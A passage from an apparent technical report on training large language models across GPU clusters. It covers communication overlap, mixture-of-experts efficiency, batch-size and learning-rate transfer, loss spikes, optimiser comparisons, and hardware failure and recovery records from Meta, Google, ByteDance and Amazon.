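Part of the gain from overlap comes from shortening the waits in tensor parallelism, which MegaScale uses among the eight GPUs in a node. Between some of the multiplications, each GPU holds the activations for only an eighth of the tokens, which saves memory. It needs the activations for all the tokens before it can multiply them by its part of the next table. Ordinarily, it would wait for all of them to arrive and then start. MegaScale does this instead:

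1. The software cuts the multiplication into chunks, each covering some of the tokens.
2. The GPU multiplies the chunk it already has while the next chunk arrives from another GPU.
3. It continues in this way until it has processed all the tokens.
4. After a second multiplication, each GPU has only partial results, which the GPUs must add together. Each GPU sends off one finished chunk while it computes the next.

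Suppose the activations take 2 milliseconds to arrive and the multiplication takes 8. The two steps take 10 milliseconds in sequence. If the activations are split into four equal chunks, the GPU waits half a millisecond for the first chunk and then computes without a break, so the total is 8.5 milliseconds. In ByteDance's test, overlapping the steps this way raised MFU from 53.3% to 55.5%.

Overlapping communication with computation doesn't always save time. Small multiplications use a chip less efficiently than large ones, so splitting the work too finely wastes time. Communication also slows down the computation running beside it. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found that this slowdown can be larger than the time saved. They tried two overlap schemes at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute,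 and adopted neither. But *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports that fine-grained overlap cut the time per step by 7% to 13% in ByteDance's later system for mixture-of-experts models. Even when a method like this is published, a team has to measure whether it helps on its own model and cluster.

### Mixture-of-experts models and newer chips

Most of these tests involved dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which are harder to train efficiently. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do best, take about 70% of the running time for the dense Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Sorting and routing the tokens adds about 9% to the time a layer takes, even after optimisation.

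Ai2's experience suggests that know-how can go out of date. Tao and colleagues tested the institute's existing software, which was built to train its dense Olmo models, on eight B300s with a small mixture-of-experts model. They kept adding experts while holding the computation per token almost constant. The old software slowed down as the model grew, because it gathered the parameters of all the experts for every small piece of the batch, although each token used only four. The new software, which uses expert parallelism, kept most of its speed. The team changed several parts at once, so the test doesn't show how much each one contributed.

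With the new software, Ai2 reached an MFU of 34% to 40% on jobs of 16 to 512 B300s, for models with 13 billion to 1.2 trillion parameters. These figures don't isolate the effect of adding GPUs, because the batch, layout and number format also changed between jobs. They also somewhat overstate the MFU of real training, because the team sent tokens to experts at random, which spreads the work more evenly than a trained router usually does. Ai2's jobs ran at 768 to 903 trillion operations a second per GPU, while NVIDIA reports 1,233 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 on its GB300 system. The models and networks differ, so skill explains only part of that gap, if any.

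*MegaScale-MoE* includes a cleaner test of layout alone. ByteDance's engineers trained six mixture-of-experts models on a single node of eight H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, with their other optimisations switched off. Dividing the work by experts and by position in the text gave 15% to 33% higher MFU than tensor parallelism on all six. They then trained a larger model on 480 to 1,440 GPUs, increasing the batch size in proportion. Tripling the number of GPUs reduced Megatron-LM's throughput per GPU by less than 3%, while the choice of software made a difference of 74% to 79%.

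Tests also confirm that slower links hold back faster chips. Fernandez and colleagues trained the same model on A100s and H100s, with the best layout for each, and MFU fell from 60% on the A100s to 41% on the H100s. The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's peak speed, but the job ran only about 2.2 times faster. *MegaScale-MoE* describes a similar decline for mixture-of-experts models and attributes it to memory that hasn't kept up with arithmetic. Some tuning therefore has to be redone for each generation of hardware.

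### Problems that short tests miss

All these measurements are brief. The Brown team timed three passes, and Fernandez and colleagues ran 60 steps and discarded the first 10. Tests this short would probably have missed a problem in ByteDance's long training runs, where MFU gradually declined even though the forward pass, the backward pass and the update took as long as before. Jiang and colleagues found that some GPUs were reaching the gradient exchange later than others, and that the lag grew as training went on. They traced it to small irregularities in the code, such as the automatic clearing of unused memory, and fixing these largely eliminated the decline.

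Short tests also tend to run on healthy machines. ByteDance noticed that identical jobs ran at different speeds depending on which machines they used, and found that about 0.5% of the machines were unusually slow. Certain machines took about 10% longer to do the same computations, and removing them raised MFU by 0.7 points. If slow machines are spread at random, a job on 8 nodes has a 96% chance of avoiding them all. A job on 1,536 nodes (12,288 GPUs) would include about eight on average, and would almost certainly include at least one.

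Throughput figures leave out start-up time as well. On 2,048 GPUs, Megatron-LM took 1,047 seconds to set up communication between the GPUs, which wastes about 600 GPU-hours every time a job starts. The delay would have been too short to notice on a few nodes. Its main causes were a shared record that handled one request at a time and a procedure that repeatedly made all the GPUs wait for one another. ByteDance cut the delay to under 5 seconds.

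Another reason for caution is that a system's builders usually publish the comparisons that favour it. ByteDance compared MegaScale with a version of Megatron-LM from January 2023, and Ai2 compared its new software with its own old software. The size of these gains is therefore uncertain, particularly over current versions of rival systems. The basic finding is better supported, because Fernandez and colleagues had no system of their own to promote and still gained 53% by changing the layout.

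These tests measure how much good tuning speeds up training. They support the claim that cluster training is hard, but they provide little evidence about how many people can do it, because none of them gave the same job to an experienced team and an inexperienced one. Much of the software is open, and ByteDance published its methods in enough detail for others to try them.

Speed is also useful only if the model still learns as well. ByteDance tested its changes to the model's design, and its new optimiser with a batch four times as large, on a model with 13 billion parameters. The loss was about the same as before. The speed tests used a model more than 13 times as large, and their timings couldn't show whether its loss would also stay about the same.

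## Controlled tests of learning: do small-run settings carry over?

Comparing how well models learn takes much longer than measuring how fast they train, because each model has to train far enough for its loss to be a useful comparison. Nobody can afford to do this many times at full size. Teams therefore tune small models and use the same settings for the large run, which usually has a bigger batch, a wider model and more data. Any of these changes can shift the best settings.

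Language models improve so slowly with extra computing that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computing, according to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A slightly wrong learning rate triggers no error message, but the team could have trained an equally good model with much less computing.

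### Batch size

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. With a small batch the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch removes enough noise to roughly halve the number of training steps needed. Once the batch is large enough to give nearly the true gradient, doubling it again saves almost no steps.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula and checked it on eight tasks, including image recognition and computer games. To reach a given loss, the number of steps *S* and the amount of data *E* satisfy

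$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

Here *S*<sub>min</sub> is the fewest steps that could reach the loss, with an enormous batch, and *E*<sub>min</sub> is the least data that could, with a tiny one. The critical batch size is *E*<sub>min</sub> divided by *S*<sub>min</sub>. At that size, training takes twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of steps. For any other batch size *B*, the formula gives

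$$E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

Suppose a model needs at least 1 trillion tokens and its critical batch size is 4 million tokens.

| Batch (tokens) | Data needed (tokens) | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.25 trillion | 1,250,000 |
| 4 million | 2 trillion | 500,000 |
| 16 million | 5 trillion | 312,500 |
| 64 million | 17 trillion | 266,000 |

If every GPU handles the same number of tokens per step, a batch of 64 million tokens needs 16 times as many GPUs as a batch of 4 million. The job would finish less than twice as fast and use 8.5 times as much compute. The GPUs would look busy throughout, and MFU could be high.

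The critical batch size measured in a short test run is too small for a long run, by a predictable amount. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of models at the chip company Cerebras, the largest with 3.3 billion parameters. For each batch size, they varied the amount of data, fitted a curve to the losses, and used it to estimate how much data was needed to reach the same target loss. The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the training data and didn't depend on the size of the model. They note that Zhang and colleagues found almost the same relationship in 2024 with a different set-up. Zhang's formula gives the batch size that needs 20% more data than the minimum, as 22.91 × (training tokens)<sup>0.47</sup>. The last column of this table divides that batch size by the H100's threshold of 2,475 tokens per GPU, to show how many GPUs plain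 data parallelism could keep busy.

| Training data (tokens) | Batch that needs 20% extra data | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.1 million | about 460 |
| 1 trillion | 10 million | about 4,000 |
| 15 trillion | 36 million | about 14,000 |

A team that tuned its batch size on 10 billion tokens and kept it for 15 trillion would leave most of a large cluster underused. However, the last row is a long extrapolation, because Zhang fitted the formula on a model with 302 million parameters.

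Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size changes during a run. They took saved copies of Ai2's OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, continued training each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. For both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 texts of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. McCandlish and colleagues had proposed an estimate that needs less compute, based on the noise in the gradients, but it was too low by several orders of magnitude.

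This suggests starting with a small batch and raising it. Merrill and colleagues did so with the 1-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch twice, from 1,024 to 4,096 texts. This took 43% fewer training steps than keeping the small batch throughout, and the final loss was 2.543, against 2.549 for the small batch and 2.551 for the large one. The differences in loss are tiny, and each figure comes from one run. The levelling-off is harder to interpret, and Merrill and colleagues leave open whether their curve fits the square-root rule. If the critical batch size really stops rising at 17 million tokens, longer training won't make room for more GPUs indefinitely.

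The 2018 formula also assumes that smaller batches always need less data. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that this isn't true under a schedule common in recent models, which holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. They trained five models of up to 1 billion parameters. Smaller batches needed less data to reach a high loss but more to reach lower losses. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the critical batch size with a minimum batch size, below which the model can't reach the target loss, and an optimal batch size, which reaches it with the least data. Both rise as the loss falls, which is another reason to raise the batch size during training. However, they used the same learning rate for every batch size, so retuning it for each one might shrink the effect. *How to Allocate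 Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes another formula, which has a best batch size and still gives diminishing returns for large batches.

The ceiling also depends on the optimiser. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, the version of Adam used for most language models, with Muon and SOAP, two newer optimisers that treat each table of parameters as a whole instead of scaling every parameter separately. AdamW's results got worse as the batch grew, while Muon and SOAP still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 61.9 on coding tests when trained with Muon on 75 million tokens per step, and 62.2 when trained with AdamW on 25 million. Changing the optimiser can therefore let a team use about three times as many GPUs on the same job.

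Users of public supercomputers reach the limit early because they have the nodes before they have a model that needs them. Foreman warns that jobs under INCITE, a US programme that awards supercomputer time, call for about 2,000 nodes, which pushes training past the critical batch size. Foreman advises choosing the batch size first and using the remaining GPUs to split up the model.

### Learning rate and width

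A model's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token as it passes through the layers. Widening a model changes its best learning rate. With Adam, every parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large its gradient. Each output of a layer is a sum with one term per input, and the updates line up with the inputs, so their effects add up. If the width doubles and the learning rate stays the same, one step changes the layer's output by twice as much. A learning rate that suited the small model can make the large one unstable.

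The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, is a set of rules that keeps this change the same at every width. For most layers under Adam, the rule is

$$\text{learning rate}_{\text{large}} = \text{learning rate}_{\text{small}} \times \frac{\text{width}_{\text{small}}}{\text{width}_{\text{large}}}$$

If a learning rate of 0.008 works best at a width of 512, a model with a width of 8,192 should use 0.0005. Other rules set the size of the parameters' random starting values. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed that in translation, language modelling and image recognition, settings tuned on a small model under such rules were close to the best for a much larger one, without tuning the large model.

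The theory behind muP covers models that grow wider while the number of steps and the batch size stay fixed. Moving to a cluster usually changes both. Even when only width changed, Qiu and colleagues found that settings did not transfer perfectly with Muon, SOAP and similar optimisers. The rules for Adam don't apply to these optimisers, so the researchers derived a new rule for each. The new rules helped, but for some optimisers the best learning rate still drifted at realistic widths, and holding it steady required further corrections to the updates.

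A larger batch needs a higher learning rate, but how much higher is less clear. With the Adam optimizer, the usual argument is that random fluctuations in the updates grow with the square of the learning rate and shrink as the batch grows, so the learning rate should rise with the square root of the batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a measured exponent of 0.56 instead of 0.5. For a batch 16 times as large, that means a learning rate 4.7 times as high instead of 4 times. When the learning rate was scaled this way, the loss stayed within 0.004 across batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. Tao and colleagues also found that the square-root rule needed a small correction.

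An older rule raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which would make it 16 times as high. Foreman tried proportional scaling on Argonne's 80-billion-parameter model, and training broke down at step 7 instead of step 29. In a smaller test there, a recent optimiser called mano reached a lower loss than AdamW with 48 texts per batch (3.63 against 3.80). With 384 texts per batch and the learning rate tuned for 48, mano's loss was higher than AdamW's (2.88 against 2.71).

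Training length is another weak point, because the best learning rate under muP tends to fall as the data increases. Bergsma and colleagues recommend keeping the learning rate and adjusting the weight decay, a setting that makes AdamW shrink every parameter slightly at each step. Weight decay gradually erases old updates, so it controls how much of the training run the final parameters reflect. That share is

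$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta \times \lambda \times D}$$

where *B* is the batch size, *η* the learning rate, *λ* the weight decay and *D* the amount of data. The best share fell with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. If a team trains the same model on four times the data, with the same batch and learning rate, the best share halves and so does the best weight decay. The rule also held for models outside the fit, including one that took about 1,000 times as much computing as the smallest. At a fixed learning rate, the best weight decay rises in proportion to the batch, and tuning it gave a lower loss than tuning the learning rate at six of the eight batch sizes they tried.

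Mixture-of-experts models have, in effect, several batch sizes at once. One of the models that Khona and colleagues trained has 128 experts and sends each token to six of them. With a batch of 25 million tokens, each expert processes about 1.2 million on average, while the layers that all tokens pass through process all 25 million. Tao and colleagues found that scaling the experts' learning rates by the share of experts in use didn't help, even though the experts' smaller batches would seem to be a reason to give them a different learning rate.

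Small runs can still help predict good settings for a larger model. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned models of 130 to 520 million parameters on different amounts of data, changing one setting at a time until no single change improved the loss. Most settings kept the same best value across model sizes and amounts of data. For AdamW, four of the eight settings they varied needed retuning (learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size), and for Muon only the learning rate did. They fitted a curve to each setting that needed retuning and used it to predict the best value for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A full search at that size lowered the loss by at most 0.003 compared with the predicted settings. The whole project used 128 small TPUs, roughly equivalent to 12 H100s.

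### Loss spikes

The best learning rate changes gradually with scale, but a model can go from stable to unstable quite suddenly. A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss during training. It sometimes passes, but in other cases the model never recovers or the numbers overflow.

One cause is attention, the part of each layer where a token takes in information from other tokens. The model gives each pair of tokens a score by multiplying two lists of numbers, then converts the scores into shares that total 100%. Scores of 2 and 1 become shares of 73% and 27%. If the numbers in the lists grow during training until the scores are 20 and 10, the first token's share is 99.995%. A small change in the parameters can then switch almost all the attention from one token to another, which makes the loss jump. Rounding makes this worse, because the usual 16-bit format can only represent multiples of 0.5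 between 64 and 128.

The model's final outputs can also cause problems. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, and the same conversion turns these scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so all the scores can drift up or down together without changing the loss. Eventually they get so far from zero that rounding errors distort the differences.

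*Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities* (2023) reproduced both problems in small models by raising the learning rate, so researchers can study them without a cluster. To limit the scores, Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, rescales the two lists before multiplying them. Kimi K2, another Chinese model, was trained with a variant of Muon that shrinks the parameters producing the two lists whenever a score passes a set limit. A small penalty in the loss can stop the final outputs from drifting.

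A small model doesn't always show how serious an instability will be in a larger one. Khona and colleagues found an example in the optimizer SOAP, which rotates the gradients before scaling them. To save time, the standard version recalculates the rotation only every ten steps or so and leaves out the newest gradient. With large batches, the gradients change so fast early in training that the rotation is out of date. In a model with 621 million parameters, this caused oscillations and loss spikes, which a team could easily have dismissed because they died away and training converged. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the same flaw made training diverge. Recalculating the rotation at every step, with the newest gradient included, fixed the problem.

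Warnings were even less useful for Argonne's 80-billion-parameter model. The team first tried a range of learning rates on short runs to find the highest safe one. The optimiser Mano appeared to have the widest safety margin, yet it failed first, at step 5. AdamW failed at step 9 and SophiaG at step 14. The loss was still flat one step before each failure. Several other teams have also had loss spikes in real runs.

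### Do better methods stay better?

Researchers on small budgets also try to improve the training recipe, but a gain in a small model is useful to a leading developer only if it holds in a large one. Optimisers are a good test of this because papers often claim that a new one trains 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, meaning that AdamW needs that many times as much data to reach the same loss.

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimisers after tuning each one separately. They found that much of the speedup claimed over AdamW came from tuning AdamW badly. Many papers had copied its settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The lead of the best ones shrank as models grew, to only 1.1 times as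 fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where the models they trained did no better on tests of ability. A curve fitted to these results predicts that Muon, one of the optimisers tested, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues dispute the decline. In their tests, Muon, SOAP and a related optimiser stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with muP rules for each optimiser and a weight decay inversely proportional to width. Without those rules, the lead disappeared quickly. The researchers suspect that earlier studies chose poor settings for their larger models, where careful tuning is impractical. The objection is plausible, but Wen and colleagues did check AdamW's predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters. The same check for Muon would have made the disagreement easier to resolve. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for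 Optimizers* (2026) describes a similar split in the wider literature, where one study found Muon up to twice as efficient and another found that gains vanish when the settings scale incorrectly.

Larger runs favour Muon, though they don't cleanly measure its speedup. In tests by Khona and colleagues, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with Muon scored 58.2 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 54.5 with AdamW at the same batch size, and the two scored equally on coding. With a 72-billion-parameter model and twice the batch size, Muon scored higher on coding (63.5 to 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 to 84.0). These models are mixtures of experts that use only 3 and 8 billion parameters per token, so they don't directly test Wen's prediction for 7 billion. Still, Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, was trained with a Muon variant, which suggests that at least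 one leading developer found the gain worthwhile.

The number of GPUs a laboratory has can even affect which optimiser performs best in its tests. In a parallel study, Semenov and colleagues ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon, the reverse of what Wen and colleagues found. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned tests apparently ran on one to eight H100s and used 20,000 to 100,000 tokens per batch, a range in which methods that reduce noise help most. Wen's tests used at least 400,000 tokens per batch. A researcher with one node might therefore choose an optimiser that is the best for that node but not for a cluster.

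Short tests can mislead in the same way. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimisers changed as the learning rate fell towards the end of training. At Argonne, after 1,000 steps on a 2-billion-parameter model with 48 texts per batch, Muon had the lowest loss and SophiaG had by far the highest. In long runs with 6,144 texts per batch, SophiaG reached the lowest loss and Muon diverged after about 1.1 trillion tokens.

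However, many successful ideas started small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing was used for the original paper on each one. About half would have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s, and about half with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 running at 400 trillion operations a second could do that in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 took hardly any operations, because they calculate the same result more efficiently, but some of these needed many GPUs at once. The sharding method ZeRO, for example, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

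These figures cover only the computing used in the published experiments, which is less than it takes to get an idea into a leading model. Barnett leaves out failed attempts and most later validation at scale, and counts a minor refinement the same as the transformer. The requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a substantial number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Among innovations that need substantial computing, the median will be about 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy 1,000 H100s for about a month.

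Together with the optimiser tests, this suggests that small teams can still invent useful methods but often can't prove that those methods work at scale. The teams depend on a larger organisation to try their methods, which has to choose among many ideas that all looked good in small models.

### How far cheap runs can predict

A team with one or two nodes can do most of the routine tuning. The smallest model in the study by Bergsma and colleagues takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, or roughly an hour on one H100 at the same speed, so the team can run hundreds of trials. It can use them to predict the learning rate, weight decay and batch size for models that take 1,000 times as much computing, provided it changes model size and training length separately and uses the right rule for its optimiser. Much of this know-how is now public.

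These tests used far less computation than the largest training runs. The biggest model that Bergsma and colleagues used to check their rules took about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train, while Llama 3 took 19,000 times as many. The largest runs by Khona and colleagues took about 5 × 10²² operations, and Llama 3 took about 760 times as many. The rules may hold up to the scale of Llama 3, but few organisations can afford to check.

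Teams have to test stability at the real model size and batch size. Some of these tests can be short, as Argonne's were, but they need the whole cluster. The failed SophiaG attempt used about 6,100 node-hours, according to Foreman. Other failures, like Muon's after 1.1 trillion tokens, appear only in a long run. A team without regular access to a cluster can therefore start with good settings and still use a large part of its allocation finding out that they aren't stable.

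## Operating logs of large clusters: how often jobs break

Even a job with good settings stops when its hardware breaks. Several companies have published records of how often this happens on their clusters, how long recovery takes and how much training time they lose. These records make it possible to check the earlier estimates, which assumed a constant failure rate and a fixed restart time.

### Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs

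Salpekar and colleagues describe a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had about nine interruptions a day, or 2.3 per 1,000 servers, and still reached an effective training time of 95% to 97%. The log lists 678 unexpected interruptions, which would take about 74 days to accumulate at that rate.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Drives, GPUs and other devices on a server's internal (PCIe) links | 122 | 18.0% |
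| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty computation in a GPU | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Numerical errors, including silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Everything else | 205 | 30.2% |

The main causes had changed since an earlier version of the job. Faulty computation had been the most common cause until Meta fixed specific faults and aggressively removed malfunctioning GPUs. Device faults had been negligible, but they increased, partly because of a bug in the drives' built-in software.

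Automation handled most of these interruptions well, but the 37 numerical ones often needed engineers, who spent several hours to several days on each investigation. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million, and the engineers worked out which server held them. All 37 numerical interruptions came from seven servers. Faults are similarly concentrated on a 504-GPU cluster in Korea, where three of the 63 servers account for more than half of all exclusions, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026).

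When a job hangs, Meta uses a tool that collects each GPU's record of the exchanges it has joined. The tool follows the chain of GPUs waiting for one another until it reaches the one holding up the rest. Meta tested the tool by causing about 1,500 failures on jobs with hundreds of GPUs, and the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

### From 32,000 to 100,000 GPUs

Restarting took much longer at about 100,000 GPUs. Meta keeps spare servers ready, because requesting a full set of GPUs again could take five minutes. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) says Meta built its own version of NVIDIA's communication software for Llama 4. Even with this software, reconnecting the GPUs took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, while a normal step took about 20 seconds. Altogether, a restart took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every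 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, which is the 44% mentioned earlier.

Salpekar and colleagues' figure of one failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs works out to 6.4 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At the rate Meta recorded on 32,000 GPUs, a cluster of that size would fail only every 50 minutes, or 2.3 times per 1,000 servers a day. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another. The figure may be a projection from RSC-1, one of Meta's older clusters, where Kokolis and colleagues measured almost the same rate, 6.5 per 1,000.

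The difference changes the result a lot. With a failure every 50 minutes and the same 10-minute restart, ordinary synchronous training would reach (50 − 10) ÷ 50 = 80%, the same figure Salpekar and colleagues give for their new method with a failure every 18 minutes.

### Training on while one part restarts

The new method avoids stopping the whole job for a full restart. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 H100s into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, spread over four buildings. Every replica holds a complete copy of the model, as in ordinary data parallelism. When a GPU fails, the job continues as follows:

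1. The software in the other replicas waits 60 seconds for a response, then drops the failed replica from the gradient exchange.
2. Each remaining replica checks whether all its GPUs had finished exchanging gradients. If so, it updates its parameters. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
3. The 11 remaining replicas continue training with a slightly smaller batch.
4. The failed replica gets a replacement server and restarts in the meantime.
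5. When it is ready, it copies the latest parameters and optimiser figures from a healthy replica while the others compute the next step. It adds only zeros to that step's gradients but receives the total, so it can make the same update as the others.
6. All 12 replicas then train together again.

Repairing the failed replica still takes 10 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the whole job stops for only 3 of them. For the other 7 minutes, 11 of the 12 replicas are training:

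$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

(The published formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68% and is probably a misprint.)

In the actual test, the job stalled for about 3 minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. Meta traced 90 seconds of this to a feature that smooths power use and to a software bug. It had found a fix for each but had not repeated the test. With the measured stalls, the effective training time would be about 72%.

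Both figures come from a single short test in which the team deliberately shut down a replica. The effect on the model is also uncertain at that size. On 256 GPUs, the team trained models on 500 billion tokens while removing up to three replicas at once, and found no clear difference in the final results.

Google has used a similar method in a full training run. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its system continues with fewer groups of TPUs after a local failure, at about 97% of normal speed. Each interruption lasts tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more when the job waited for replacement machines. The chips were computing for 93.4% of the run. About half of the remaining time went into these adjustments and half into rare cases in which the method failed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the run used several pods of 8,960 chips each,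 in more than one data centre, and that Gemini 1.0 had spent 97% of its time computing at a smaller scale. This run is stronger evidence than Meta's test that training can continue through failures, although Google doesn't say how many there were.

Even Meta couldn't regularly test its software on 100,000 GPUs, so it built a tool that imitates a job of that size on ordinary processors, without doing the real calculations. In one early version, the replicas needed 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. The team cut this to 0.7 seconds before the GPU cluster was ready.

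### What smaller jobs experience

Kokolis and colleagues' study of RSC-1 and RSC-2 covers 24,000 A100s and 4 million jobs. More than 40% of the jobs on RSC-1 used a single GPU. Hardware failures ended only 0.2% of jobs there, so most users would rarely have seen one. But the jobs they ended accounted for 18.7% of the GPU time, because large jobs are much more likely to fail. Most of that time wasn't lost, since the jobs could resume from a checkpoint.

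The largest jobs, on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs, had an effective training time of about 90%. This figure is partly an estimate, because Meta couldn't reliably track the time spent on saves and restarts and assumed five minutes for each.

On a shared cluster, a large job's failure also affects other users, because restarting the job can push lower-priority jobs off their GPUs. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, displacing other jobs 548 times in total. Such displacements accounted for 16% of the computing time that RSC-1 lost to hardware failures.

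### Failures without an error message

Failures are often hardest to fix when engineers can't tell where the fault is. Over three months, Wan and colleagues identified 38,236 failures with a clear signal and 5,948 without one in ByteDance's language-model jobs. Most of those without a clear signal were hangs, in which the job stops making progress but doesn't crash. The communication software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before it reports an error. Engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang manually. On 9,600 GPUs, a delay that long would waste over 14,000 GPU-hours.

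When a job hangs, ByteDance's system now compares what the processes on every machine are doing. Most healthy machines are stuck at the same point in the code, waiting for the others, so the system treats any machine at a different point as possibly faulty. It then looks for a group that contains all of these machines, such as a pipeline, and replaces every machine in that group. In a 9,600-GPU job, a pipeline has eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty. ByteDance accepts losing six or seven healthy machines because the job can restart sooner. After one hang it replaced six machines, and several days of testing then found defective GPU cores in two of them.

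If a fault remains after the system has replaced suspect machines, restarted the job and undone recent code changes, the system runs a smaller version of the job on separate groups of machines. Suppose it first tests 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, in groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group from 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups them so that the numbers in each group are six apart, and the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. ByteDance needed this method for 1.2% of failures in 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. Restarting on the same machines was enough for 22.7%.

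Two of ByteDance's jobs on 9,600 GPUs show how much of the work involves code.

| What resolved the incident | Dense model, three months | Mixture-of-experts model, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing machines after a clear error | 128 | 71 |
| Replacing a group of machines without a clear error | 15 | 9 |
| Undoing a code change | 12 | 14 |
| Restarting to change code or data on purpose | 20 | 31 |

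Excluding the planned restarts, the mixture-of-experts job had 94 incidents in one month, while the dense job had 155 in three months. Wan and colleagues say that mixture-of-experts training needs many custom optimisations, which make code problems and restarts more likely. But ByteDance also replaced machines more often in the mixture-of-experts job, so code problems can't explain the whole difference.

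### Slow machines and uneven work

A job can also lose a lot of time without stopping. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 jobs that each used at least 128 GPUs at ByteDance between January and May 2024. They recorded how long each operation took, then simulated the same job with equal times for operations of the same kind. They found that 42.5% of the jobs ran at least 10% slower than their simulated versions, and that the delays wasted 10.4% of all the GPU-hours.

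Faulty machines accounted for most of the delay in only 1.7% of the slowed jobs, although those jobs took about three times as long as they should have. Uneven division of the work was a much more common cause. In 39% of cases, most of the delay came from the last stage of the pipeline, which has to score every possible next token in addition to processing its layers. Moving layers between stages by hand made one test job 9.9% faster, but the work was still unevenly divided.

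Differences in text length affected 21% of the slowed jobs. The attention calculation grows with the square of a text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens requires 32 times as much attention calculation as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens, even though the total number of tokens is the same. A GPU that gets the long text therefore finishes later.

Larger jobs didn't lose more time than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because ByteDance's on-call engineers watch very large jobs closely and optimise them better. If so, skilled staff prevented much of the time loss that larger jobs would otherwise have had.

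Hardware caused far more trouble at Amazon. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes "grey nodes", which pass the standard tests but slow down real training. For example, one GPU at 77°C ran at 1.38 GHz, while another at 50°C ran at 1.93 GHz. In another case, a GPU's network card failed and the communication software sent that GPU's data through another GPU's card. The job kept running and no alarm went off, but every step took about 0.3 seconds longer.

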